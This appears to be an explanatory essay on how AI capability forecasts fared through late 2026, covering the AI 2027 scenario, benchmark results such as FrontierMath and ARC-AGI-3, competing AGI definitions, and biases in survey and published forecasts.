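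The group calculates that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60 per cent. Both dates imply that the coder arrives near the end of 2026 in the scenario itself, about 20 months after its publication. These are simple extrapolations, whereas in February the group had also allowed for slower growth in computation and staff, which moved the start of the scenario's rapid acceleration from late 2027 to mid-2028.

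The scenario did less well on politics. It predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and made acquiring computing power a priority, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign of this. The group also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were as secure as the scenario's OpenBrain, since neither company could fully protect itself against its own AI agents. The largest forecasting error was on a survey measure of public attention to AI. The forecasters wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, but people who grade their own work are more likely to question a measure when they have done badly on it.

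### What AI could do by late 2026

AI progressed much faster on difficult tests in 2026 than most people had expected. In July 2025 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

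Two months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The hypothesis is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians usually need months to check a long proof, so it is too early to treat the problem as solved. The claimed proof was also a collaboration, so it is little evidence of what Claude could have done without a mathematician to direct it.

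ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar games by trial and error, without instructions. People can solve all the games. The best AI score was 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that the same model, Astra, scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models, so its lower score is the fairer comparison with other models. The other harness preserved Astra's reasoning between requests, so the model did not have to work out again what it had already learned about a game. That higher score may be closer to what a customer with the right software would get.

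AI agents were also doing a lot of ordinary technical work. METR's *June 2026 progress report* finds that they did significant engineering at AI companies. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents completing very large software projects when a computer can easily check the results.

The results are much weaker where success is hard to check. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. OpenAI's agents still needed human help on most of the longer research tasks they completed. Two papers are a small sample, and the experiment predates GPT-6 Astra, so a newer model might do better.

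AI can also succeed at a task very inefficiently. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish the children's game Pokémon Red, but it needed about 112,000 steps, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

The tests have flaws. Epoch AI found errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath problems before it published the corrected version. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found 2 to 42 per cent of questions in other popular tests were invalid, depending on the test. Such errors usually make a good model look worse than it is, but a model trained on a test's answers can look better than it is.

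### Has strong AI already arrived?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era" and later said he personally thought AI had reached AGI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then announced that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society points out. Bauschard (2026) notes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI itself made no official declaration, and calls Astra "proto-AGI".

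After the Riemann announcement, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived, but he did not name a model or offer specific evidence. He had previously forecast AGI by the end of 2026, so he was judging his own prediction.

Yann LeCun replied that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while AI companies with billions of hours of driving data still don't have a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes his complaint that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. One reader answered that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another said that driverless taxis already carry paying customers.

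Strong AI does not require a robot body, so clumsy robots are not evidence against it. LeCun's point about learning is more relevant. A capable person can learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of instruction and practice. A system that needed vast amounts of new data for every job could not replace such a person across most fields.

Several definitions are in use, and they set very different standards.

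| Definition | What the system must do | Main evidence missing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | The cognitive tasks that most people typically do | Reliable performance on everyday tasks as well as on tests |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | Whole jobs done without human help |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert performance in every such occupation |
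| LeCun's objections | Learn practical skills about as quickly as people do | Fast learning in the physical world |

People who think AGI is here tend to judge AI by its best performances, such as difficult mathematics, while sceptics look at what it still does badly. Under a definition like the Forecasting Research Institute's, a system that fails in even one occupation is not AGI. A definition based on most tasks allows for a few weak areas. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, adds that the meaning of AGI has shifted since the term was used only in technical papers.

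If strong AI means doing the cognitive work of a capable person across most fields, the public evidence does not show that it had arrived by November 2026. AI companies' agents still needed frequent help with research, one of the fields where the companies have tried hardest. But nobody has tested the newest models across most fields, so the evidence does not rule it out.

### How group forecasts moved

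AI Impacts runs the largest regular survey of AI researchers, asking when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A later survey moved the 50 per cent date to 2042. Secondhand summaries of these surveys can be unreliable. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, for instance, gives the 2023 survey's 50 per cent date as 2040.

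The 2023 AI Impacts forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. The 50 per cent date was 2047 for machines that could do every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap between them is far larger than the change in dates from one survey to the next.

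In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when AGI would arrive. The median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80 per cent chance. Combining the experts' medians, which is only roughly valid, gives about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so the chance reaches 50 per cent only after 2050.

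The Institute also reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is a good reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does, but we can't infer from it how much earlier. Experts might predict too late a date for AI to master a mathematics test and still be right about when it will master every occupation.

Metaculus has two well-known questions on the subject. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a February newsletter, gives dates of February 2028 for "weakly general AI" and July 2033 for the first general AI system. By late July, the first date had moved six months later, to August 2028, and the second had moved nine months earlier, to October 2032. The second question is harder and requires, among other things, that a robot assemble a complicated model car. The first requires a single system to pass several specific tests, so its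 date depends partly on when someone runs them. That may be why it moved later while AI was improving.

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project have also moved in both directions. They moved later during 2025, but in the first quarter of 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

These groups disagree partly because they are forecasting different events. AI could meet Legg's definition of minimal AGI in 2028 and still not beat nine in ten professionals in every office job until the 2040s. But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Metaculus's harder question requires physical skills that the Forecasting Research Institute's question does not, yet the Metaculus date is more than 17 years earlier.

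### Which forecasts do people remember?

People remember forecasts that were spectacularly wrong or surprisingly right. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Sceptics still quote him, but few people quote his more cautious colleagues. Moravec and Legg attract attention now because their dates look plausible. Most people who chose the same dates for worse reasons, or who reasoned the same way but chose worse dates, have been forgotten.

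*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* points out that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to score, so any scorecard is biased towards numerical claims over strategic claims, which may matter more.

To get a fairer sample, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 statements about AI that assistants at MIRI had gathered, publishing the results in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of these statements, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when the forecaster made it. If people in every decade choose a date about twenty years away, their forecasts contain very little information about when AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050, 24 years after its survey, fits this pattern, but the dates from Metaculus and the AI Futures Project do not.

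Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that they had based this on a misread spreadsheet column. They thought the column identified experts, but it recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

AI Impacts corrected the collection and sorted the forecasters by occupation. People working specifically on general AI expected it earlier than other AI researchers did, and people who made public statements gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. Both differences suggest that published forecasts are biased toward early dates, since people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it and write about it. The correction removed the evidence that experts know no more than anyone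 else, without providing evidence that they know more.

Forecasts registered in advance avoid much of this problem because the failures stay on record. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews one such survey. Epoch AI wrote it with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which organized the survey. On average, participants expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 81 per cent. They also predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn, so adjusting all their forecasts towards faster or slower progress would not have fixed both errors.

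Even a short extrapolation of a steady trend can fail. In July 2025, a reader commenting on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (wingspan, 2025) noticed that successive Claude models had gained about 3.5 percentage points a month on SWE-bench Verified, and calculated that the score would reach about 83 per cent by the end of August. It still had not reached that level by the end of December.

Individual forecasters can also test themselves this way. In January 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* listed an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, from playing games to mathematics. It gave AI an 80 per cent chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20 per cent chance of managing each harder one. If those probabilities are accurate, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Ten results are too few to establish that a forecaster is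 reliable, but they arrive within a year, whereas a single prediction about strong AI may not be settled for decades.
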